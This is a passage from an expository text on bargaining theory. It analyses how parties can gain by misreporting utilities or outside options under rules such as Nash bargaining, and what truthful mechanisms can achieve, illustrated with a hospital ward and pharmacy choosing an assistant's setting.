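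If A lowers its reported value for y only slightly, to 0.5 or above, the outcome is still y. If A goes below 0.4, the two reported values for y add up to less than 1. According to these reports, some lottery between x and z is then better for both departments than y, so the Nash rule selects x or z with equal probability. This gives A a true utility of only 0.50. A's best lie is therefore just above 0.4, but only because B has reported 0.6. If B had reported 0.8, A could have gone down to 0.21 and raised its true utility to 0.75. A knows that it gains by understating its value for y, but it needs to know B's report to choose by how much.

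The pharmacy can make the same calculation. The table gives the true utilities, with the ward's first.

| | Pharmacy reports 0.6 | Pharmacy reports 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Ward reports 0.6 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.51, 0.66 |
| Ward reports 0.41 | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 |

If both lie, they get the coin toss, which both like less than the compromise they could have had. The game resembles chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each department does best to lie if the other is honest, and to be honest if the other lies.

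But honesty raises a department's utility only from 0.50 to 0.51 when the other lies, while lying raises it from 0.60 to 0.66 when the other is honest. A department choosing between these two reports should therefore lie unless it thinks the other is at least 88% likely to lie. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each lies about 88% of the time and averages 0.52. The departments lose most of the value of the compromise, although both would have been content with y.

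The dominant lie for dividing a good does not apply here, because the parties choose from a short list and may report any value for the middle option. Kannai (2005), in *Remarks concerning concave utility functions on finite sets*, notes that the concept of a least concave utility is problematic when there are finitely many options. The hospital could imitate the ban on risk-loving reports by refusing any value below 0.5 for y. If it also broke ties in favour of y, the outcome would always be y and neither department could gain by lying. This works well for departments that value y at 0.6, but a department that valued it at 0.2 would be unable to report that.

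### When the rankings are private too

If a party can also lie about how it ranks the outcomes, no report is dominant, even when the parties are dividing goods. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) instead looked for equilibria of the misreporting game between two parties dividing several goods, and found that some of these equilibria lead to the same result as a market.

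Suppose the ward and the pharmacy must divide 100 hours of nursing time and 100 hours of pharmacist time. With n nursing hours and m pharmacist hours, the ward's utility is n^0.3 × m^0.2 and the pharmacy's is n^0.4 × m^0.6. If both reported honestly, the Nash rule would give the ward about 43 nursing hours and 25 pharmacist hours.

For comparison, suppose each department started with 50 hours of each kind and could trade them one for one. The ward would want 60 nursing hours and 40 pharmacist hours, and the pharmacy would want the rest. Economists call this an equal-income competitive equilibrium.

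The departments can also reach this division by lying. Both report that every hour of either kind is worth the same to them, so that only the total counts. This is false for both, but neither can gain by changing its report:

- The Nash rule gives each party at least half of the highest utility it has reported, as long as disagreement is worth nothing. By its own report, the pharmacy's maximum is 200 hours, so it gets at least 100.
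- The ward therefore gets at most 100 hours in total, whatever it reports. Its favourite way to make up 100 hours is 60 of nursing and 40 of pharmacist time, which it already has.
- The same reasoning applies to the pharmacy.

Given these reports, every division that gives each department 100 hours is equally good. Sobel's game therefore lets the parties propose how to break ties as well as report utilities. Both propose the division with 60 and 40.

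Sobel proved that, for a class of rules including the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, every market division of this kind is an equilibrium outcome, provided nobody may ask for more of a good than exists. The converse also holds for two parties. If both report linear utilities in equilibrium, meaning fixed rates of exchange between the goods, the outcome is a market division according to their *true* preferences. As with a single good, attitudes to risk do not affect the outcome. An honest report would have given the ward fewer hours by revealing its caution, which the equilibrium lies conceal.

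Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended the result to any number of parties, who may start with different holdings and keep them if they fail to agree. The extension also covers any bargaining rule that, judged by the reported utilities, leaves no mutual gain unused and no party worse off than under disagreement. In all these cases, every market allocation is still an equilibrium outcome of the misreporting game.

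With more than two parties, Kıbrıs needs another assumption for the converse, *interiority*, which means that each party prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. Suppose two parties report different rates of exchange. The rule exploits every apparent gain from trade, so it leaves one of them without any of one good. That party would rather have kept its original holdings, and an honest report would have guaranteed it something at least as good. So in equilibrium all parties must report the same rate, which acts as a market price.

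### Shared goods

Kıbrıs then considers a *public good*, which all parties use in the same amount and pay for out of a private good. The counterpart of a market allocation is a *Lindahl allocation*, in which each party faces a personal price for the public good. At these prices, all parties want the same amount and their payments cover its cost.

Every Lindahl allocation is again an equilibrium outcome of the misreporting game. The converse is weaker than for private goods, because it requires assuming interiority even with two parties. Without that assumption, an equilibrium with linear reports can be inefficient.

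In Kıbrıs's Example 10, two parties each own half a unit of the private good, and a unit of the public good costs one unit of the private good. With x units of the private good and y of the public good, party 1's utility is x^(1/5) × y^(4/5) and party 2's is x + 2y. The example uses an artificial rule. If party 1 reports that a unit of the public good is worth more than 2/7 of a unit of the private good, the rule picks party 1's favourite among the outcomes that leave party 2 at least as well off as under disagreement. Otherwise it picks party 2's favourite among the outcomes that leave party 1 at least as well off as under disagreement. Both choices are based on the reported utilities.

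In one equilibrium, party 1 reports exactly 2/7. The parties produce 0.7 units of the public good, party 1 keeps the remaining 0.3 units of the private good, and party 2 keeps none. If they produced 0.8 units and party 1 kept 0.2, party 1's utility would rise from 0.59 to 0.61 and party 2's from 1.4 to 1.6. But if party 1 reports a higher fixed value to try to get more of the public good, the rule switches to the outcome that is best for party 1 according to that false report, which makes party 1 worse off.

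Nobody is likely to adopt a rule with such an abrupt switch. But another of Kıbrıs's examples applies to any continuous rule of the kind he studies. If both parties understate the public good's value by enough, they produce none of it, and neither can gain by changing only its own report.

Suppose a ward and a pharmacy each have a budget of 50, which they can keep or spend on a shared drug database. Each unit of money spent on the database is worth 0.6 to each department, or 1.2 in total. If they spend everything, each gets a benefit worth 60 instead of the 50 it started with. Now suppose each claims that its benefit per unit is only 0.1. The reported total is then 0.2 for each unit spent, so they build nothing. If the ward alone tells the truth, the reported total is still only 0.7. The ward could get the database built by overstating its benefit, but it would have to pay at least 0.9 of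 every unit spent, because the pharmacy can't be asked to contribute more than the 0.1 it reported. Each unit is worth only 0.6 to the ward, so the ward keeps its money.

This example also has a good equilibrium. If both departments report 0.5, they can build the whole database and share the cost equally. The theory does not explain how they would come to choose these reports instead of 0.1.

### How much comfort to take from equilibrium lies

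Sobel's and Kıbrıs's work provides the best argument for tolerating misreports. If lies lead to an efficient market outcome from a fair starting point, a designer may have little reason to prevent them. But the argument depends heavily on which reports the parties make.

It covers equilibria in which everyone reports a linear utility. Gómez notes that Sobel also found an equilibrium with nonlinear reports in an example that was not "pathological". Kıbrıs suggests that a planner could either limit the parties to linear reports or tell them in advance that such reports lead to a desirable outcome. Either approach might help with private goods, but neither would have saved the database, since both departments' reports were linear.

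Reaching equilibrium is a greater difficulty. In the staff-hours example, both departments had to report an exchange rate of one for one. That rate balances the ward's wish for nursing time against the pharmacy's wish for pharmacist time, so neither department could have worked it out from its own preferences alone. To find its equilibrium report, each needs much of the information that the bargaining rule was supposed to collect. A party dividing a single good under the Nash rule does not have this problem, because reporting a straight-line utility function is its best response to any concave report.

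The argument is also strongest for private goods, which the parties can divide and trade. The choice between x, y and z is closer to a public good, since both departments get the same setting. Kıbrıs's results assume that everyone knows what each party owns and would keep if the talks failed, and he points out that the parties might lie about this too.

### Points for heirlooms and lists of acceptable items

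Some procedures allow only linear reports. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) describes the fair-division website Spliddit, which asks people dividing a set of objects to spread 1,000 points over the objects. The paper compares two rules for turning the points into shares. One is a version of the egalitarian rule that first scales each person's points so that receiving everything counts as 1. The other, which the paper calls the competitive rule, maximises the product of the utilities, as the Nash rule does when disagreement is worth nothing.

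Under the egalitarian version, people can profit from a small lie by understating the value of objects they are going to receive and exaggerating the value of those they are not. They then appear to be getting little, and the rule compensates them. In one example with three people, a person who values one object at 3 and two others at 1 each receives 55/59 of her favourite if she reports truthfully. If she reports 2.5 instead of 3, she gets all of it. She could achieve the same by raising each of the other two values to 1.2.

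Under the competitive rule, a small lie about an object that a person does not receive has no effect on the outcome. Lying about an object she does receive can benefit her, but whether she should overstate or understate its value depends on everyone's reports. In an example from Bogomolnaia and colleagues, the best report for a true value of α is √α, so a person whose true value is 0.25 should report 0.5, while one whose true value is 4 should report 2. This is consistent with the result about a single good, because the parties there could lie only about their attitude to risk, while here they lie about how they would trade one object for another.

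In the running case, the departments already use scales from 0 to 1, so the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give the same results. If the ward reports 0.5 for y and the pharmacy is honest, both rules mix in x with probability 0.09, and the ward's true utility rises to about 0.64. The Nash rule would still choose y. Under the egalitarian rule, even slight shading raises the liar's utility, so a cautious liar has more to gain than under the Nash rule and less need to know how close it is to the coin toss.

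*Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (Aziz and Brown, 2020) shows that the Nash rule is not strategyproof even when people cannot report how strongly they prefer an item. The paper studies lotteries that assign one item to each person, where people report only which items they like. A person's utility is 1 for an item they like and 0 for any other. The disagreement point is a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of every item.

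Their example has five people and five items. Persons 1 and 2 like only the first item, persons 3 and 4 like only the second, and person 5 likes the other three. If everyone is honest, person 2 gets the first item with probability 1/2. Suppose person 2 falsely claims to like the second item as well.

| | Person 2 honest | Person 2 claims to like the second item too |
|---|---|---|
| Person 2's reported utility under disagreement | 1/5 | 2/5 |
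| Person 2's chance of the first item | 1/2 | 11/20 |
| Person 2's chance of the second item | 0 | 1/10 |
| Chance that person 1 gets the first item | 1/2 | 9/20 |
| Chance that person 3 gets the second item, and the same for person 4 | 1/2 | 9/20 |

Person 2 has no use for the second item, but their chance of getting the first has gone up by 1/20. The false claim makes an equal lottery look twice as good for person 2, so the Nash rule has to give person 2 more to produce the same gain over disagreement. Most of the extra comes from the second item, but persons 3 and 4 are competing for it, so the rule also gives person 2 more of the first item, at person 1's expense.

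If the rule maximised the product of the utilities without subtracting the disagreement utilities, nobody could gain by lying in this setting. Person 2 gains by lying only because the rule also calculates the disagreement point from the reported utilities.

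## Misstated outside options, 1953–2025

A party to a negotiation can improve its share by overstating what it would get if the talks failed, because bargaining rules measure gains from this disagreement point. Voters have no reason to lie about their outside options, because an ordinary vote binds everyone and does not take into account what would happen without a decision.

Suppose A and B have 100 to split, each cares only about its average share, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The Nash rule gives each of them 50. If A falsely claims that it could get 30 elsewhere, the rule gives A that 30 and half of the remaining 70, for a total of 65. If A claims a and B claims b, A's share is (100 + a − b)/2, so each unit A falsely adds to its claim moves half a unit from B to A. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give the same result here.

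The gain stops when the two claims add up to more than 100. No split then satisfies both, so A and B get only their true outside options, which are worth nothing. If B claims 40, A's best claim is 60, since a claim of 61 would prevent a deal. Any two claims that add up to exactly 100 form an equilibrium, because each party gets what it claimed and would get less by claiming more or less. Two claims of 100 also form an equilibrium, in which both get nothing. A party that exaggerates its outside option therefore has to guess how much the other will claim, unlike a party that exaggerates its boldness over a single good, which can choose its lie in advance.

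In the hospital, the ward could claim that a rival product would be worth 0.4 to it if the talks failed. The Nash rule would then choose x with probability 1/4 and y otherwise, which raises the ward's true utility from 0.60 to 0.70 and lowers the pharmacy's to 0.45. If the pharmacy also claimed 0.4, the rule would return to y. If both claimed 0.7, no setting or lottery would satisfy them, and the assistant would stay off. When the departments lied about the value of y, the worst result was a coin toss worth 0.5 to each, whereas lies about outside options can leave them with no agreement at all.

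Other standard rules are open to the same lie. Van Damme and Lang (2025) point out in *Two-person bargaining when the disagreement point is private information* that under all major bargaining solutions, a rise in a party's disagreement utility either moves the outcome in its favour or leaves it unchanged. They link this property to the advice in *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and Ury's 1981 negotiation manual, that a better alternative gives a negotiator more power.

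### Real alternatives and threats

A party can also follow that advice honestly, by improving its outside option. If A spends 10 to secure a real alternative worth 30, the Nash rule gives it 65, or 55 after the expense. B gets 35, the same as if A had lied about having the alternative, and their combined payoff falls by 10 because A paid for an alternative it never uses. Checking A's claim would not prevent this loss, because the claim is true.

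Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his bargaining theory to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. In the first stage of his game, each party commits to what it will do if they fail to agree. These threats determine the disagreement point from which the parties then bargain.

Suppose A and B would each have 40 without a deal and can share 100 with one. The Nash rule gives each of them 50. Now suppose A can cut off a service that B relies on, which would reduce A's payoff by 10 and B's by 40. If A commits to doing this when talks fail, disagreement would leave A with 30 and B with nothing, so the rule gives A 65 and B 35. A's share depends on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs, so A benefits from any threat that would hurt B more than it would hurt A.

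B now has less than the 40 it would have had without negotiation. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that bargaining from such threats can lead to worse outcomes than a Nash equilibrium, in which each party does the best it can for itself.

Nash's model needs binding commitments because A would not want to lose 10 to punish B after talks failed. Without a commitment, the threat is a bluff and works like a false claim about the disagreement point. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

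Credibility also matters for an outside option that a party must choose to take. In 1986, Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky argued for what economists call the *outside option principle*, which van Damme and Lang summarise as the view that non-credible options are irrelevant. Suppose A and B take turns making offers, both lose from delay, and they would normally settle at 50 each. A cannot get more by threatening to leave for 30, because it would get 20 less by leaving than by settling. If A could leave for 60, B would have to offer 60, but no more.

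| What B believes A could get elsewhere | A's share if this is the disagreement point | A's share under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 90 | 95 | 90 |

Under the principle, A gains nothing by exaggerating its outside option up to 50, but above 50 it gains a full unit, instead of half, for each extra unit that B believes. The middle column still applies if the talks might collapse for reasons outside the parties' control and leave each with its outside option, or if an arbitrator puts the parties' claims into the Nash formula.

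### Haggling over one object

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a sale in which each side knows only its own value for the object. The seller's outside option is to keep the object, so a seller who overstates its value for the object overstates its outside option. Likewise, a buyer who understates its value understates what it would lose by walking away.

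A buyer and a seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise, the seller keeps the object. Suppose the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12.

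The seller's price follows from the buyer's offers, which are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If the seller raises its price s slightly, it gains half of the increase on every remaining sale, which is proportional to (3/4 − s)/2, but it loses the sales where the buyer's offer was only just high enough, each worth s − c. At the best price the two are equal, so s − c = (3/4 − s)/2, which gives s = 2c/3 + 1/4. The buyer's formula can be derived in the same way.

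A seller with a cost of 0.30 therefore asks for 0.45. A buyer with a value of 0.60 offers 0.48, and they trade at about 0.47. But a buyer with a value of 0.50 offers only 0.42, so there is no sale, even though it would have created a gain of 0.20. Under the two formulas, trade takes place only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4.

If trade occurred whenever v exceeded c, the average gain would be 1/6. The equilibrium yields 9/64, or 84% of that. Lying prevents the 44% of worthwhile trades that would produce the smallest gains.

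### Why full efficiency needs a subsidy

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether a better procedure could recover the lost trades. They proved that no procedure can meet all of these requirements:

- Honesty is an equilibrium.
- Neither trader expects to lose by taking part, given what it knows about its own value.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never when the seller values it more.
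- Nobody else puts in money.

The theorem assumes that the traders care only about average gains, and that their values are independent and can fall anywhere within two overlapping ranges. If the ranges do not overlap, the problem can disappear. For example, if the seller's cost is never above 40 and the buyer's value is never below 60, both traders always gain from trading at a fixed price of 50.

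The theorem holds because an efficient procedure would have to pay the traders more to be honest than their trades are worth. In the case with values between 0 and 1, a seller with a cost of 0.50 could claim a cost of 0.51. It would then sell 49% of the time and earn 0.01 more per sale than a seller whose cost really was 0.51. To keep it honest, the procedure must give it an expected profit about 0.005 higher than that seller's.

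Adding up these steps from a cost of 1 down to c shows that a seller with cost c must expect to gain at least (1 − c)²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible sellers. Buyers need an average of 1/6 for the same reason, making 1/3 in total. The trades create only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

This argument works only if the possible values lie close together. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with each equally likely. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade without lying or a subsidy, even though the ranges overlap.

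The next table compares procedures for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gains follow from the conditions for trade.

| Procedure | Trade takes place if | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade with a subsidy of 1/6 | v is above c | 1/6 | 100% |
| Sealed prices, equilibrium above | v is at least c + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Price fixed at 1/2 | c is at most 1/2 and v at least 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% |
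| Broker who maximises profit | v is at least c + 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised, voluntary procedure can do better than the second row in this case. The revelation principle guarantees an honest version, which collects the true values, refuses any trade with a gain below 1/4, and sets the price at (v + c + 0.5)/3, but this version recovers none of the lost trades.

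A fixed price is strategyproof because each trader only accepts or rejects it, and it still achieves three-quarters of the possible gain. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that at most half of the possible gain is lost if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. A designer who wants complete honesty may therefore lose little of the gain, at least if it knows roughly where the values lie.

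The broker gets both traders to report honestly by offering the seller v − 1/2 and charging the buyer c + 1/2, so that neither trader's report affects its own price. But the broker keeps half of the gains from the trades that remain, and a mediator with an interest in the outcome can waste more of the potential gains than the traders' lies would have.

The impossibility also depends on how the traders value money. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade becomes possible if the traders are sufficiently risk-averse, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. The paper's 2015 version lists several proofs that the efficiency loss disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

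### Bargaining within the limits of honesty

In his 1979 article on the revelation principle, Myerson treated a bargaining outcome as feasible only if some rule could reach it with honesty as an equilibrium. He then chose among the feasible outcomes using a version of the Nash solution that Harsanyi and Selten had proposed in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972). This version multiplies together the gains of every possible type of each party, with each gain raised to the power of that type's probability.

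Suppose A and B again have 100 to split, and B's outside option is worth nothing. A's is worth either 0 or 80, with equal probability, and only A knows which. Applied to the true values, the Nash rule would give A 50 if the option is worth 0 and 90 if it is worth 80. A would therefore claim 80 even when the option is worth 0.

Myerson's method maximises √g × √h × k, where g is A's expected gain if its outside option is worth 0, h is A's expected gain if that option is worth 80, and k is B's expected gain.

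| A's report | What the rule does | A's expected utility if the report is true | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Splits the 100 equally | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | Gives A all 100 with probability 1/2, otherwise no agreement | 90 | 0 |

An A with no outside option gains nothing by claiming one worth 80, because it would get either 100 or nothing with equal chances, for an average of 50, the same as if it told the truth. The risk of failure deters the false claim because failure is worse for a party with no outside option. A does as well as it would if the Nash rule were applied to its true outside option, and B bears the whole loss. When A does have an outside option of 80, B gets nothing instead of 10, and half of these negotiations fail although an agreement would have created a gain of 20.

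### When only the outside option is private

Van Damme and Lang show that with two parties, often no rule can avoid these failures and still respond to A's outside option. In their model, everyone knows how much each party values every possible agreement, and that some agreement is better for both than no agreement. Each party's only private information is its disagreement payoff.

The argument is simple if the two payoffs are independent. Under a rule that always produces an agreement, the parties never take their outside options, so A's true option doesn't affect which agreements it prefers. If one report led to a better result on average than another, A would choose it over the other whatever its true option was. A rule that always produces an agreement and gives A no reason to misreport must therefore give A the same expected utility for every report.

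In the example above, such a rule would have to give A at least 80 on average even when A has no outside option, because an A with a real option worth 80 would otherwise leave. So B can either guarantee an agreement by always paying as if the claim were true, or accept some risk of no agreement.

Van Damme and Lang give the example of two people who must decide which of them gets a dollar that they cannot divide, with each getting 25 cents if they fail to agree. The more cautious person values a certain 25 cents more, relative to a gamble for the dollar. When both people's attitudes to risk are known, the standard bargaining rules therefore give the more cautious one a better chance of the dollar. But if these attitudes are private and both people are known to prefer a coin toss to disagreement, a rule that treats them alike, always reaches agreement and gives neither a reason to lie must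 use a coin toss.

Van Damme and Lang prove that linking the outside options does not help a rule do better if the parties can trade utility at a fixed rate, as when they split money, and every combination of outside options remains possible. If A's option tends to be good when B's is poor, B has some reason to believe A's claim. But under a rule that always reaches agreement, one party's gain is the other's loss. Each can guarantee itself a certain average by choosing its reports suitably, and the two guarantees add up to the whole amount, so neither can expect more than its guarantee, whatever its outside option.

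With the hospital's settings, the departments cannot trade utility at a fixed rate, because both prefer y to a coin toss between x and z. In such cases the result still holds if the outside options are independent or if one party's option has at most two possible values, but van Damme and Lang construct an exception with three types of each party. With three or more parties and linked outside options, they also find an honest rule that always reaches agreement and still responds to the parties' reports.

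Requiring equal gains makes the problem much worse. If the outside options are independent and the parties can pay each other money, a rule that gives both the same expected gain, whatever their outside options, must always result in disagreement, except possibly when both options are at their worst. When the outside options are known, the parties can always divide the gains equally.

Van Damme and Lang doubt that the parties would accept a rule that sometimes ends in disagreement. In the example with an outside option of 80, both parties would want to reopen the talks after a failure, since 20 is still available. But if A expected this, failure would no longer deter a false claim. Such a rule therefore works only if the parties can commit to not reopening the talks.

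### Checking the claim or fixing the default

The most direct remedy is to verify outside options. If B can check that A has no alternative, A gains nothing by claiming 30, and the split returns to 50 each. In the sale of a single object, checking one side is enough for efficiency. If an auditor can establish the seller's cost, the price can be set at that cost, and the buyer will buy exactly when it values the object more. But the trader whose value nobody checked then receives the whole gain from trade.

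A rule can sometimes deter false claims about outside options by comparing the parties' reports. Suppose two departments can split 100 if they agree. A rival supplier has sold one licence, worth 60 to its holder if they disagree, and both departments know that exactly one of them holds it. A rule could give 70 to the department that claims the licence and 30 to the other, and impose disagreement if both or neither claim it. If the holder is honest, the other department gets 30 by admitting that it has no licence and nothing by lying. The rule works because two identical claims cannot both be true. This example follows one from van Damme and Lang.

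*Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) studies agreements whose terms depend on facts that become verifiable by the time the parties carry them out. It describes equilibria in which the parties always agree.

An auditor can confirm that the ward has a contract for a rival product, but not how much the ward values that product compared with the assistant's three settings. In the dollar example, everyone can see the 25 cents, but each person's attitude to risk is private. Verification also doesn't stop parties from paying for real alternatives, making real threats, or lying about the agreements themselves.

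A designer could instead fix the disagreement point. The hospital might announce that if the departments fail to agree, it will toss a coin between x and z. If everyone knows the departments' rankings, this default is worth 0.5 to each on the 0–1 scale, whatever they say about y. Claims about a rival product then cannot affect the outcome, but the ward can still gain by understating its value for y. If it reports 0.55 instead of 0.60 and the pharmacy is honest, the Nash rule mixes in x with probability 0.03 and the ward's true utility rises to 0.61. That report had no effect when disagreement meant switching the assistant off.

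A fixed default also works only if the parties cannot leave. If a rule awards 50 to each party regardless of A's claim, and A's outside option is really worth 80, A will refuse and the gain of 20 will be lost. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found procedures that induce honest reports, are efficient and need no subsidy, but some parties may expect to lose by taking part. A hospital could require its departments to use such a procedure, but two independent firms could refuse.

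## Whether a truthful rule can use strength of preference, 1977–2020

Even if the hospital can stop its departments from walking away, it still has to choose between the compromise y and the extreme settings x and z. Both departments prefer y to a coin toss between x and z if they value y at 0.6, but prefer the coin toss if they value y at 0.3. The hospital cannot tell from rankings which case applies, and a department asked for its utilities may gain by lying.

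### Honest rules that use chance

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that make no use of chance. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), Gibbard worked out which rules become possible when voters submit rankings and the outcome is a lottery. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, state his theorem for voters who are never indifferent between two options. It says that the strategyproof rules are exactly the mixtures of two types of strategyproof rule:

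- A *unilateral* rule uses only the ballot of one fixed voter.
- A *duple* rule can only choose between two fixed options.

A mixture applies one of these rules, chosen at random with odds that do not depend on the ballots. The table shows three mixtures in the running example, where each department values y at 0.6.

| Rule | Chance of y | Each department's utility | Chance of x if both rank it first |
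|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a department and adopt its favourite (random dictatorship) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Draw a department and toss a coin between its top two options | 1/2 | 0.55 | 1/2 |
| Draw two options and hold a majority vote, with a coin toss for ties | 1/3 | 0.53 | 2/3 |

Random dictatorship never picks y, so each department gets 0.5 instead of 0.6. The other two rules sometimes pick y, but they can also reject an option that both departments like best.

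No mixture avoids this trade-off. Suppose a rule must satisfy *unanimity*, meaning that it picks any option that every voter ranks first. Then every rule in the mixture must satisfy unanimity too. A duple rule fails when the unanimous favourite is not one of its two options. A unilateral rule depends on only one voter's ballot, so it must always pick that voter's favourite. This leaves only random dictatorship, which may give some voters better odds than others.

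A strategyproof voting rule that satisfies unanimity must be a random dictatorship, even if voters report utilities instead of rankings. This result is usually credited to a 1980 working paper by Aanund Hylland. In *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) attribute versions of it to Barberà and colleagues (1998) and to Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007). These versions assume that voters may hold any ranking, that they report utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the rule meets some further conditions.

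An example from Ehlers and colleagues with a single voter shows why unanimity matters so much. The voter ranks x first, y second and z last, and reports a value of s for y. The rule then picks x with probability 1/2 − s²/4, y with probability s/2, and z otherwise. If the voter's true value for y is t, their expected utility is

1/2 − s²/4 + ts/2,

which is highest when s = t. So the voter reports honestly, and the outcome depends on how strong their preference is. But a voter who values y at 0.6 gets x with probability 0.41, y with probability 0.30 and z with probability 0.29, although they would rather have x for certain. The rule learns the voter's value for y by offering a choice between lotteries, all of which are worse for the voter than x. Unanimity forbids such lotteries.

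### What continuity rules out

Ehlers and colleagues, whose paper became a journal article in 2020, replace unanimity with a condition on how smoothly the outcome responds to reports. They let voters report any positive numbers, without a fixed scale, and prove three results about strategyproof rules:

- The outcome does not depend on the unit or zero of a voter's utilities, except perhaps for a negligible set of reports.
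- There are no exceptions if the outcome varies continuously with the numbers as long as the voter's ranking stays the same.
- If this continuity is *uniform*, the outcome depends only on the rankings. Uniform continuity means that for any given limit on the change in the lottery, there is a single size of change in the report that stays within it, whatever the original report was.

The first result holds because, once the other voters' reports are fixed, a strategyproof rule in effect gives the voter the best lottery on a menu. Changing the unit or zero of the voter's utility scale does not affect their preferences over lotteries, so it can change the outcome only if two lotteries tie for best, and such ties are rare.

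The third result follows from comparing the reports (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) for x, y and z. Because the unit does not matter, dividing both reports by 1,000 leaves their lotteries unchanged. The new reports, (0.001, 0.0009, 0) and (0.001, 0.0001, 0), are less than 0.001 apart. Dividing by larger numbers brings the reports as close together as we like, so uniform continuity requires their lotteries to be as close as we like too. Since the division never changes the lotteries, they must have been identical from the start. A voter who likes y almost as much as x therefore gets the same lottery as one who barely prefers y to z.

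Ehlers and colleagues defend continuity because a small change in a report should not greatly change the outcome. That is reasonable, but uniform continuity is a much stronger condition than it sounds. The proof relies on reports in which every option is worth almost nothing, and a rule never receives such reports if it asks voters to rate their worst option 0 and their best 1. On that scale, the single-voter lottery above varies smoothly with s and still depends on how strong the voter's preference is. The theorem is therefore a weaker argument against cardinal rules than Hylland's result, at least if a rule can fix the scale.

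The theorem also does not apply to rules that jump from one outcome to another. Suppose everyone knows that the departments' rankings are opposed. The hospital could choose y if both departments say they prefer it to a coin toss between x and z, and toss the coin otherwise. This *consent rule* is strategyproof, because a department's answer matters only if the other has agreed to y, and the department is then choosing between y and the coin toss. If both value y at 0.6, both agree to y and get it.

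The outcome jumps when a department's value for y crosses 0.5, but at that point the department is indifferent between the two outcomes. Hylland's result assumes that voters may hold any ranking, so the consent rule does not contradict it. If both departments could rank x first, the consent rule might still choose z.

### How much welfare honest rules can guarantee

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen measure the worst-case loss from requiring strategyproofness. They divide the expected 0–1 scaled sum under a rule by the highest scaled sum of any option, and look for the utilities that make this ratio lowest. The table gives their results for three options and a large number of voters.

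| Type of strategyproof rule | Share of the highest total that the rule can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | about 0.50 |
| Best rule that uses one randomly drawn voter's ranking | 0.610 to 0.611 |
| Best rule that uses only rankings | 0.616 to 0.641 |
| Best rule that uses one randomly drawn voter's utilities | more than 0.660 |
| Any rule | less than 0.94 |

The ward and the pharmacy show why random dictatorship can lose half of the total value. If both value y at almost 1, choosing y gives a total of almost 2, but random dictatorship gives a total of 1.

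Rules that use utilities can do better than any rule that uses only rankings. The rule that achieves more than 0.660 mixes random dictatorship with Feige and Tennenholtz's lottery, whose odds depend on how much the drawn voter values their second choice. Its advantage over the best possible ranking rule is proven but may be as small as 0.02.

The guarantees become very weak when there are many options. With m options, random dictatorship guarantees roughly 1/m of the highest total. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen give a better rule. With probability 3/4 it picks at random from all the options, and otherwise it draws a voter and picks at random from that voter's top √m options. This guarantees at least 0.37/m^(3/4) of the highest total, which is less than one part in 2,000 for 10,000 options. They also prove that no strategyproof rule that uses only rankings can guarantee more than a constant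 times 1/m^(2/3), but they leave open how much better a cardinal rule could do.

These worst-case results assume that the designer knows nothing about the voters. Some rules do much better if the designer knows their rankings or how likely different utilities are.

### Lies under the scaled sum

In the running case, the 0–1 scaled sum picks y if the departments' reported values for y add up to more than 1. Otherwise x and z tie, and we assume the hospital tosses a coin to choose between them. If the departments report honestly, this rule always achieves the highest possible total.

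But a department can gain by lying. Suppose the ward values y at 0.6 and the pharmacy values it at 0.3.

| Ward's report for y | Reported total for y | Outcome | Ward's true utility | Pharmacy's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (honest) | 0.90 | Coin toss between x and z | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.71 (false) | 1.01 | y | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The ward gains 0.1 and the pharmacy loses 0.2. Under the Nash rule, the ward gained by *understating* its value for y, so someone who knows only that a department lies cannot tell whether to correct its report up or down.

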